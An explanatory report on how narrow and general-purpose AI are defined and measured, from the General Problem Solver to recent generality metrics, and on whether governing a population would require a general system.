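# Narrow and General-Purpose AI, and Whether Governing a Population Requires a General System

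## What narrow and general mean, and what governing has to do with it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of related tasks, and people have to rework it before it can do anything else. Chess programs, spam filters and face-recognition software are narrow. A general-purpose system competently performs many distinct tasks, whether or not it matches humans at all of them. The usual example is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can translate a letter, write computer code and explain a tax form without anyone altering it between tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding category, covering systems that match or exceed humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and researchers disagree about how close any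 existing system comes.

Public bodies already use narrow systems for parts of their work. Tax authorities, for instance, use statistical models to choose which returns to audit. Governing a population is a much larger task, which means setting goals across all areas of public life, making trade-offs between them and responding to unforeseen events, with the authority to enforce the resulting decisions. Whether a narrow system could do that depends partly on what machines can do and partly on how "narrow" and "govern" are defined.

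### From the General Problem Solver to AGI

The ambition to build a general system is nearly as old as the field. In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw proposed the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to solve many kinds of problems by one method. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early account of it. The user described the objects in a problem and the operations the rules allowed. GPS compared the current state of the problem with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. If something blocked that operation, removing the obstacle became a new subgoal. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc cannot move until the others are out of the way, so clearing them becomes a subgoal,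 which produces further subgoals. For a different puzzle, the user wrote new objects and operations but did not change the part of the program that did the solving.

That separation outlasted the program. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), McCarthy, one of the field's founders, credits GPS as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from any particular subject, but judges it a failure as a general problem solver. Most problems do not consist of turning one expression into another by permitted steps, and most of the knowledge people use to reach their goals does not fit into rules of that form. Even when a problem did fit, there were soon too many possible sequences of steps for a computer to search. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), the project still helped establish general intelligence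 as a goal of the field, because people at the time mostly blamed the implementation rather than the idea.

McCarthy chose generality as the subject of his 1971 Turing Award lecture but could not get his thoughts into satisfactory written form. When he returned to the subject fifteen years later, he described the problem as "almost as unsolved as ever". The first symptom he gave was that a small addition to the idea of a program often forced a complete rewrite, beginning with the data structures. His example of a capable but limited program was MYCIN, which inferred from symptoms and laboratory results which bacterium was making a patient ill. MYCIN had many rules for that inference but no way to express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body.

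By the 1990s most researchers had settled on specific problems where they could show results. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, typifies that period. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes "AGI" as a term used by people who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original aim.

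Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were collecting chapters for a book on ambitious AI projects, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is "also real AI in its own sense", as he told Muehlhauser (2013) for *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel afterwards learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the term. The abstract of Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* names artificial general intelligence, along with molecular manufacturing, as a technology with consequences beyond anything in the Pentagon's plans.

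The origin of "narrow AI" is less certain. In his 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "narrow AI" with "strong AI", by which Kurzweil meant roughly what Goertzel meant by AGI. The post doesn't establish who first used the two terms as a pair.

The contrast also had a social purpose. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that one of his main aims was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. At a 2006 workshop he helped organise in Bethesda, he found that many researchers had been hiding an interest in general systems to protect their reputations. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that "AGI" was a pejorative that sorted researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, although some of the supposedly trivial work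 on games later advanced the field. Her complaint is a good reason to use "narrow" only to describe a system's scope, since a narrow system can still be valuable or dangerous and can affect many people.

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) gives a working test for narrowness that is close to McCarthy's old complaint. A system is narrow if, after a small change in context or specification, a human typically has to reprogram or reconfigure it to restore its performance. Wang and Goertzel describe AGI as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, one that extends to fundamentally new areas. *Essentials of general intelligence* emphasises learning new skills. It treats face recognition and expert systems as fixed specialisations, whereas a general intelligence can pick up new ones almost without limit. People therefore use breadth to mean both how many skills a system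 has and how it copes with tasks that nobody built or trained it for.

No one in this tradition claims that a real system could be general without limit. Goertzel holds that humans are not fully general, and that any machine with finite time and memory will learn some things unacceptably slowly. He classed the language models of 2023 as narrow, with a scope so wide that users mistake it for generality, though others dispute this classification.

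### Searle's strong and weak AI

The phrase "strong AI" already had a different meaning when Kurzweil used it. The philosopher John Searle introduced "strong AI" and "weak AI" in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Weak AI is the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and literally understands things. Searle named that claim in order to argue against it, on the grounds that running a program can never by itself amount to understanding.

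Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI is about whether a machine has a mind, not how many tasks it can do. A program that played only chess would support strong AI if it understood chess, while a system that outperformed people at every kind of office work might have no mind. Many writers nevertheless use "weak AI" as a synonym for narrow AI. Goertzel disliked this usage partly because "weak" seemed needlessly insulting to systems such as Deep Blue, "a rather strong chess player". We can set Searle's distinction aside when discussing governing, because if a machine set tax rates, ran the hospitals and responded competently to a flood, people would live under its decisions whether or not it understood them.

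### Breadth, performance and autonomy

A single scale from weak to strong can't adequately describe Deep Blue, which was very good at chess and nothing else. Goertzel proposed a formal definition of generality that separates it from degree of intelligence. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind similarly graded how well a system performs separately from whether it is narrow or general. They also defined separate levels of autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. Existing systems can easily be high in one of breadth, performance and autonomy and low in another, though discussions of future AI often describe all three as rising together.

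A modern chess program plays far better than any human, but its breadth is close to nil, and it cannot play draughts until somebody writes the code for it. A system can also be broad without being very good, as a mediocre chatbot is, and do nothing until a user types a question. According to Scientific American, the DeepMind researchers placed the ChatGPT of that time in their lowest class of AGI, "emerging", because it was about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of non-physical tasks. Later models are much stronger.

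The third case causes the most confusion. Suppose a city's housing office uses a general model only to sort tenants' complaints into five categories. The harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, confines it to that job. To an observer, the system would look much like a narrow one. But it is general even though its job is narrow, because the office could have the same model draft replies, or a new housing policy, by changing a paragraph of instructions.

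When a narrow program does a piece of public work well, this shows that the work did not require a general system, but a general model's success does not show that one was required, because a purpose-built program might also have done the work well.

Autonomy and the power to issue orders are also no evidence of breadth, although governing requires authority and authority can sound like a mark of advanced intelligence. A traffic-light controller directs thousands of drivers a day without human approval. A legislature that ties pensions to the price index in effect lets a formula set what millions of people receive. In both cases, people have given binding force to a very simple mechanism without making it more capable.

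### Two meanings of social engineering

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished two ways of deliberately reshaping a society. The piecemeal social engineer looks for the most urgent evils and tries to remedy them one institution at a time, for example by introducing unemployment insurance or reforming the schools. If a reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can trace its cause. The utopian social engineer starts with a blueprint for the whole society and rebuilds everything to match.

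Popper opposed the utopian approach partly on political grounds, because a plan on that scale demands centralised rule by a few people, who then have reason to silence complaints. He also argued that the planners cannot learn from their mistakes, because when a government changes many things at once, nobody can tell which change produced which result. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he added that a planner can easily centralise power but cannot centralise the knowledge scattered across many individual minds.

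In computer security, "social engineering" has since come to mean tricking individuals into breaching security, as when a caller pretends to be from the IT department and asks for a password. Language models are obviously useful for this kind of fraud, but stealing passwords, even on a large scale, is not governing. In this report, the phrase has a meaning close to Popper's: the deliberate shaping of a population's behaviour or institutions, for good or ill.

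Popper's distinction only partly matches the one between narrow and general AI, because choosing among reforms is not a narrow task, even if each reform is. A single reform with a measurable target, such as shorter hospital waiting lists, looks like work for a specialised system, and redesigning a whole society looks like work for a general one. But Popper's piecemeal reformer also has to decide which evil is most urgent, which means weighing bad housing against crime and illness. A system built to shorten waiting lists cannot make that comparison.

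### Two questions about governing

Whether a narrow system could govern a population is a different question from whether any system that could govern one would therefore be general. They would be the same question if every system were either narrow or general, but "general" covers a wide range of ability, and a machine might be too versatile to count as narrow while still falling well short of AGI. For example, it might run a country's finances, courts and emergency services but be very bad at proving theorems or writing a novel.

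The two questions also call for different evidence. One can investigate whether narrow systems could govern by dividing the work into levels, from shifting a single belief to running a state, and looking at what specialised programs have achieved at each. Whether governing would make a system general depends more on classification, particularly on whether "governing" means one task or thousands.

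In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue succeeded four decades later through fast search and chess-specific engineering, and it could do nothing but play chess. People had assumed that a task requiring broad intelligence in humans would also require it in machines, and the same assumption might be wrong about governing.

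There is a serious reason, however, to doubt that a narrow system could govern unaided. Chess has fixed rules and an agreed way to win, whereas a government faces wars, epidemics and inventions that its founders never imagined, and its people disagree about what it should aim for. Goertzel finds broad agreement that one mark of general intelligence is the ability to handle situations quite different from those a system's creators anticipated. If governing includes that ability by definition, then a system that governs unaided has one of the main traits of a general system, at least within public affairs. This argument no longer applies if people handle the unexpected situations and leave the routine work to the machine.

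Forecasters care whether governing requires a general system because the answer affects when AI could become able to govern. Many of them predict when AGI will arrive and treat the large political consequences of AI as following from it. If governing requires AGI, an estimate for AGI is also an estimate of the earliest date a machine could govern. If a broad but uneven general-purpose system would be enough, that date is earlier. If a collection of narrow systems would be enough, the capability could arrive before AGI, and a government or public watching for AGI as its warning sign would be watching for the wrong thing.

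## How breadth is measured

To measure how general a system is, researchers usually test it on many tasks and combine the results into a number or a grade, which can depend heavily on how they combine them.

Suppose testers score two systems from 0 to 100 in each of ten domains, such as arithmetic, translation and map-reading. System A scores 100 in one domain and 0 in the other nine. System B scores 10 in all ten.

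| Measure | System A | System B | Broader system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Standard deviation | 30 | 0 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 10 | B |
| Domains passed at a mark of 50 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Domains passed at a mark of 10 | 1 | 10 | B |

The standard deviation measures how far a system's scores lie from their average, so a low value means an even performance. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so it is zero if any score is zero. With a pass mark of 50, A is broader because it passes in one domain and B passes in none. With a pass mark of 10, B is broader.

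The right choice depends on the purpose. An office that needs competent work could give A one job and B none, no matter how even B's scores are. Evenness is also a poor measure by itself, because a system that failed every task would have a standard deviation of 0.

### Performance across all environments

A different choice of ten domains might give a different result in that example. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) avoids the choice by including every environment that a computer program can describe. The paper first defines intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

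Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is the best strategy. A more flexible agent would keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased. Legg and Hutter think almost any test or problem fits this format.

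Their measure adds up an agent's performance over all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The result is a single number between 0 and 1.

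The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all have equal weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

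Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It collects almost all the available reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue fails in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. That program would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it can learn simple patterns in many environments.

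Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is itself uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one with a given output requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it difficult to build a practical test. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter note that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small, but a difference of ten bits can change an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

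*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. The objection matters for governing because a program that described a national economy would be enormously long. Under that weighting, skill at running an economy would count for almost nothing next to skill at very simple games.

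The formula also combines breadth and performance into a single score, so the score can be ambiguous between the two. If the ten domains in the opening example were the only environments, B's total would be 10 regardless of the weights, and A would score higher whenever its one domain carried more than a tenth of the total weight. The ambiguity disappears near the top of the scale, because only an agent that does well in most simple environments can score very high.

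### The ability to acquire skills

A system's scores do not show how it acquired its skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person has to learn chess, so playing it well is evidence of a general ability to learn, but a chess program's skill may be evidence only of its programmers' intelligence.

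Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on a specified range of tasks relative to its starting knowledge and the experience it received. The measure also accounts for how different the tasks are from that experience. Suppose two systems begin with the same knowledge and learn to translate equally well, one from a thousand sample sentences and the other from a billion. They would get the same score on a skill test, but Chollet would call the system that needed only a thousand sentences far more intelligent.

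Chollet also grades systems by how far they can generalise beyond what they have encountered. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position does not generalise at all, because nothing in the game can be new to it. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, as when an image classifier recognises a cat in a photograph it has never seen. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. His examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, before ChatGPT was released, Chollet credited only humans, and possibly some other animals, with extreme generalisation, and doubted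 that even the most advanced AI systems had reached broad generalisation.

If engineers foresee a problem that a system has never encountered and write a rule for it, the system's success shows the engineers' foresight. A test of generality therefore has to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. Chollet thinks that most collections of tests fail this condition, however many tasks they contain, because developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for them. Human intelligence tests have the same weakness. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric analogy problems like those in such tests, but its programmer had worked out a general method for solving them and written it into the code. Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of visual puzzles in which the test-taker has to infer a new rule each time from a few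 examples. He designed them to require only basic knowledge that he believes humans are born with.

The scores of systems A and B are not enough to apply Chollet's measure. System B might have reached 10 in every domain after a few minutes' practice, which would be impressive, or after years of training on those exact tests.

### Generality and difficulty

Every real system fails at some tasks, so it helps to look at which ones. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) illustrates this with pocket calculators. An ordinary calculator cannot multiply numbers that are too long for it, but people still consider it a general tool for multiplication because it fails only beyond a certain difficulty. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would seem strangely specialised because it would fail on easy problems that involve odd numbers.

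They measure generality by grouping tasks by difficulty, calculating the variance of a system's results within each group, and taking the inverse of the sum of those variances. A system that solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it has no variance within any group, so its generality is infinite, however low that level is. They therefore report ability separately.

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, developed a version that does not depend on how other systems perform, provided that testers have an independent measure of difficulty. They plot the share of tasks a system solves, ψ, against difficulty, h. The area under the curve is the system's capability, Ψ. They then calculate a quantity called spread:

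$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none harder has a capability of 5 and an M of 12.5, so its spread is 0 and its generality is infinite. A system that solves half the tasks at every level also has a capability of 5, but its M is 25, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2.

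The domain scores of A and B leave out the difficulty of the tasks each system solves, which this measure depends on. Suppose that each of the ten domains contains the same mix of tasks from difficulty 0 to 10. System A solves only the tasks in its one good domain, which are a tenth of the tasks at every level, so its spread is 3. System B scores 10 in every domain whether it solves the easiest tenth of each domain or a random tenth of the tasks at each level. In the first case its spread is 0 and it is perfectly general, though weak. In the second its spread is 3, the same as A's.

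Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to tests in which the subject works out how a series of letters continues, comparing 48 people with 12 computer programs. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed on simple series that followed other patterns, and an average score would have hidden these failures.

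The weakness of this method is that the result depends on how difficulty is measured. When the same researchers compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, a type of decision tree was the most general under one measure of difficulty, and a different kind of classifier was the most general under another. In public work, it is often unclear what should count as difficult. A housing claim that takes an official five minutes may be hard for a machine if it depends on a handwritten note. Still, this kind of generality would be valuable to a government, because officials could predict where a highly general system would start to fail and send the harder cases to people.

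### Levels and degrees

Researchers who want categories the wider public can use have mostly turned to graded schemes. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents a Google DeepMind scheme that grades performance separately from breadth. It places the ChatGPT of 2023 at the "emerging" level. Above that, a "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is classed as a narrow virtuoso system.

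Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. This amounts to counting passes, so the choice of pass mark affects the result, as it did for A and B. A general system must also reach the mark on "most" tasks, which requires some agreement about what the tasks are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, praises the scheme for treating generality explicitly but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified more fully. It also notes that there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests.

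With only two categories for breadth, the scheme has no obvious place for a system that could run a state but do little else. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) inserts a "broad" category between narrow and general, for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks across several domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, go further. They object that generality comes in degrees, and that one has to know how narrow or general a system is to make reasonable forecasts about its impact. They propose five degrees above zero:

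| Degree | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

The hypothetical state-running system would be at least G.3. It wouldn't need to be G.4 unless finance, law and emergency planning together drew on most of human thought. The scheme is imprecise because its boundaries depend on how one divides thought into domains. G.3 is also so wide that it includes both ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a computer.

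Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the complexity of a system's goals separately from its generality. They rate Waymo's car high on complexity because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort, even though it only drives. They also give setting an interest rate for a national economy as an example of a complex goal. That is a single decision, and its difficulty doesn't in itself show that it requires a broad system.

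### Scores based on human abilities

Another approach takes its list of domains from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from people's test results. They cover ten core domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. They adapt human tests for AI systems and combine the results into a percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%.

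Both models had what the researchers call a "jagged" profile. They did well in domains that depend on knowledge and very badly at storing new long-term memories. The overall percentage doesn't show this unevenness. If the ten domains count equally, a score of 57% could mean 57 in every domain, or 100 in five and 14 in the rest. A system that could store no long-term memories might still reach 90%. An official with that disability could answer almost any question about housing law but would not remember the tenants they had met the day before.

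One remedy is to require a minimum score in every area. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as memory, tool use and social interaction, and records a system's worst result in each. To reach a given level, a system must meet a threshold in every family, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. System A would fail at any level that required more than zero in all ten domains, and system B would pass if the thresholds were 10 or lower. This is a strict standard for AGI, and probably too strict for many practical purposes, since a government would have little reason to reject an excellent planning system because it was bad at music.

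It is also uncertain whether the domains should come from a theory of the human mind. Chollet warned against using any list of human abilities as a strict template, because psychologists still disagree about how many abilities there are and how they are arranged, and because such a list may suit machines poorly. DeepMind researchers nevertheless took a similar approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which uses ten faculties, including perception, memory and metacognition (the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking). They argue that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) cautions that a system can have all these faculties without using them on its own initiative.

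### Whether scores rise together

Testing all ten domains would matter less if a system's results in a few of them predicted the rest. People's results in one domain do predict their results in others to some extent. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He proposed that a single underlying factor, which he called g, accounted for much of the variation in scores. Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to estimate how much of the variation in a set of scores a few such factors can explain.

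Some evidence suggests a similar pattern in machines. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo fitted a statistical model with a single underlying ability to the results of about 40 learning techniques on Atari video games. In 37 of the 41 games they could analyse, techniques with greater overall ability were more likely to reach human-level scores. They found the same relationship in 148 of 154 games and game variants from a competition for general game-playing programs. The Atari game Tennis was an exception, where weaker techniques sometimes did better, possibly because a program could avoid heavy losses by never serving.

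These results do not show that AI has a g factor. The researchers used a model that has only one ability, so they did not test how many factors the scores required. In the game-playing competition, different programs did best at different games. The techniques also all date from 2018 or earlier, so the results do not show whether the scores of language models rise together. It would not be surprising if they did, because training a larger model on more text often improves its results on many tests at once.

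We could learn little about breadth from even a very strong common factor. Imagine a hundred pocket calculators that differ only in how worn out they are. The worn ones would do worse at addition, multiplication and division alike, so a single factor would explain nearly all the differences between them, even though every one of them can only do arithmetic. As Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, g describes how performance varies across a population and does not measure the generality of any individual. When they gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation, yet some participants were highly general by the researchers' measure.

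A common factor can also hide a weakness that all systems share. Factor analysis works on differences between test-takers, so a task that everyone fails contributes nothing. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had to leave out seven Atari games because every technique performed below human level on them. Those seven games were better evidence of what the techniques could not do than the other results were.

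### The objection to finite tests

Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure general ability. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain "everything in the whole wide world". Grover walks through rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "Things You Find On a Wall", then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. A benchmark likewise contains a finite set of examples that particular people collected for particular reasons, so a high score cannot justify a claim about everything it leaves out.

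Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of tests of English. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", and researchers have cited progress on it as progress towards general-purpose AI. Raji and colleagues call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that the test does not measure what people claim it measures. They argue that designers testing general abilities would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of those abilities, but the designers of these benchmarks often used whatever data was easily available. Raji and colleagues object to calling the results general, though they don't deny that such benchmarks are useful.

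Some of the measures above answer parts of this objection. Hendrycks and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers take their domains from theories of cognition, so their choice of tasks is less arbitrary. Chollet's unseen tasks make it harder for developers to prepare for the test. Pollsters can estimate how millions of people will vote from the answers of a thousand because they know who the voters are and can select them at random, but no one has a comparable list of all the tasks that people care about. Legg and Hutter did define a complete population of environments, but nobody can compute their measure, and few people would choose its weighting for practical purposes. Raji and colleagues are therefore right about unrestricted claims to generality, but more limited claims can still be defended if the testers specify which tasks they mean.

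Testers can specify much of the range of tasks involved in governing. A state's laws, budgets and departments provide a long but finite record of what it does, and testers could sample tasks from that record. The results would reveal much more about a system's fitness to govern than a score that included music and geometry. However, the record cannot contain emergencies that have not happened yet. Testers could substitute past crises, but a language model's training data probably includes how those ended, so it would be hard to tell whether the model could handle an unfamiliar crisis or was reproducing a known answer.

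## Why the line is hard to draw

A state's laws and budgets can supply a list of tasks for testing a machine, but someone still has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, and how many tasks a system must perform before it counts as general. Critics of the distinction argue that these decisions are arbitrary. Some also deny that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people.

### Counting tasks

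A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. We could describe everything it does as that one task, or we could list millions of tasks, such as translating letters, drafting contracts and explaining tax rules.

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) illustrates the problem with a social media platform that uses a language model to translate messages. The model's purpose could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". It looks narrow if its purpose is next-token prediction and very general if its purpose is social media. But by the reasoning that makes it look general, a basic encryption routine should look even more general, because so many kinds of software rely on it.

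Measuring generality by revenue instead of by number of purposes also gives odd results. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a leaked document from OpenAI and Microsoft tied the word "general" to how much a system earns. By that standard, the software that places Google's advertisements would probably be more general than any language model, since Google's advertising revenue was about $238 billion in 2023.

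El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. A large company that sells one product also does accounting and recruitment, but its customers can't buy those services, so the company is still specialised. Likewise, a program that only recommends videos is specialised even if it has trillions of parameters. One way to count the tasks is to count the functions in a system's programming interface, the set of requests other software can send it. This works well for the video program but badly for a language model, which may have a single function that accepts any text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that some functions are more general than others and that their definition is not fully rigorous.

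A better way to separate tasks is to ask what counts as doing each one well. A good translation preserves the meaning of the original, and a good tax calculation arrives at the right sum. Someone could be excellent at translation and hopeless at tax calculation. Describing a model's work as "predict the next token" is like describing a civil servant's whole career as typing. It describes how the output is produced but gives no way to tell whether a translation is right.

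This still doesn't produce an exact count, since translating from French and translating from Finnish might be one task or two. But we can usually compare systems without an exact count. A chess program does one thing on the list and a language model does many, whether we count the languages separately or together. The difference disappears only if we describe the tasks as coarsely as "processing information", which leaves out everything users care about.

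Any list of a government's tasks depends on the same choice of description. "Assess tax returns" is one line in a ministry's plan, but it includes deciding where a person really lives, whether a payment was a gift and whether a mistake was honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that sociologists of work have repeatedly found that workers, managers and executives do more than their prescribed tasks. A list taken from official job descriptions would therefore tend to understate how broad a replacement needs to be.

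### The no-free-lunch theorem

Another objection is that no system can be good at everything, so no system is really general. Its mathematical basis is a result that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns programs that look for the best of many options by trying some of them. Let *f* be a problem, meaning a rule that gives every option a score, and let *d* be the sequence of scores a program finds in its first *m* trials. For any two search programs *a*₁ and *a*₂ that never try the same option twice,

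$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

The sum covers every possible problem and counts each one equally, so a program that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others by the same total amount.

A small game shows why. Each of four boxes in a row may contain a coin, and a player can open two. If all 16 arrangements are equally likely, the player finds one coin on average with any strategy, because the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others. Now suppose there are always exactly two coins, in neighbouring boxes, which leaves three equally likely arrangements. A player who always opens the two end boxes finds two-thirds of a coin on average. A player who opens the second box, then the first if the second held a coin and the third if it didn't, finds one and a third coins on average.

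The theorem assumes that the problems are spread uniformly, as in the first version of the game. Almost all the problems in that spread have no pattern for a program to learn. The problems people face are much more like the second version. Prices this month are close to last month's, and a flood that reaches one street usually reaches the next. The theorem does not rule out a single system that does all the work of a government, only one that beats every rival on every conceivable problem.

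In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue against definitions of intelligence that cover everything computable, including Legg and Hutter's. But Legg and Hutter give simple environments far more weight than complex ones, so the theorem's central assumption of equal weighting does not hold for their measure.

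Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favor specialists, because if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This argument isn't decisive, because skills overlap and tasks don't always need separate shares. Someone who learns to read, for example, can use that skill in every job that involves documents. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but warn that it can hurt performance when the tasks compete.

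One statistical result, Stein's paradox, even favours breadth, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss it although they prefer specialised systems. When a statistician estimates three or more separate quantities, a method that pools all the data can have a lower total expected error than the usual method of estimating each quantity from its own data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues caution that pooling may need much more computation, and that it lets someone who inserts false data in one place distort results elsewhere. Whether a system performs worse for being broad, and by how much, therefore has to be measured for the tasks in question.

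### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, claim that human intelligence isn't general either. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, such as moving around and recognising objects, and people overlook their limitations because everyone shares them. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant only by comparison with other humans, since an ordinary computer can run a program that plays much better.

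They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, because the list of tasks to test would be endless. They do not say how to decide which tasks are useful.

Goldfeder and colleagues describe SAI as close to Chollet's definition of intelligence but refuse to call it general. A machine that could learn to outperform people at everything people do would qualify as AGI under most definitions, so the dispute is largely about a word. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the word matters because it names the goal of a whole field, and researchers who believe humans are general may settle for imitating them.

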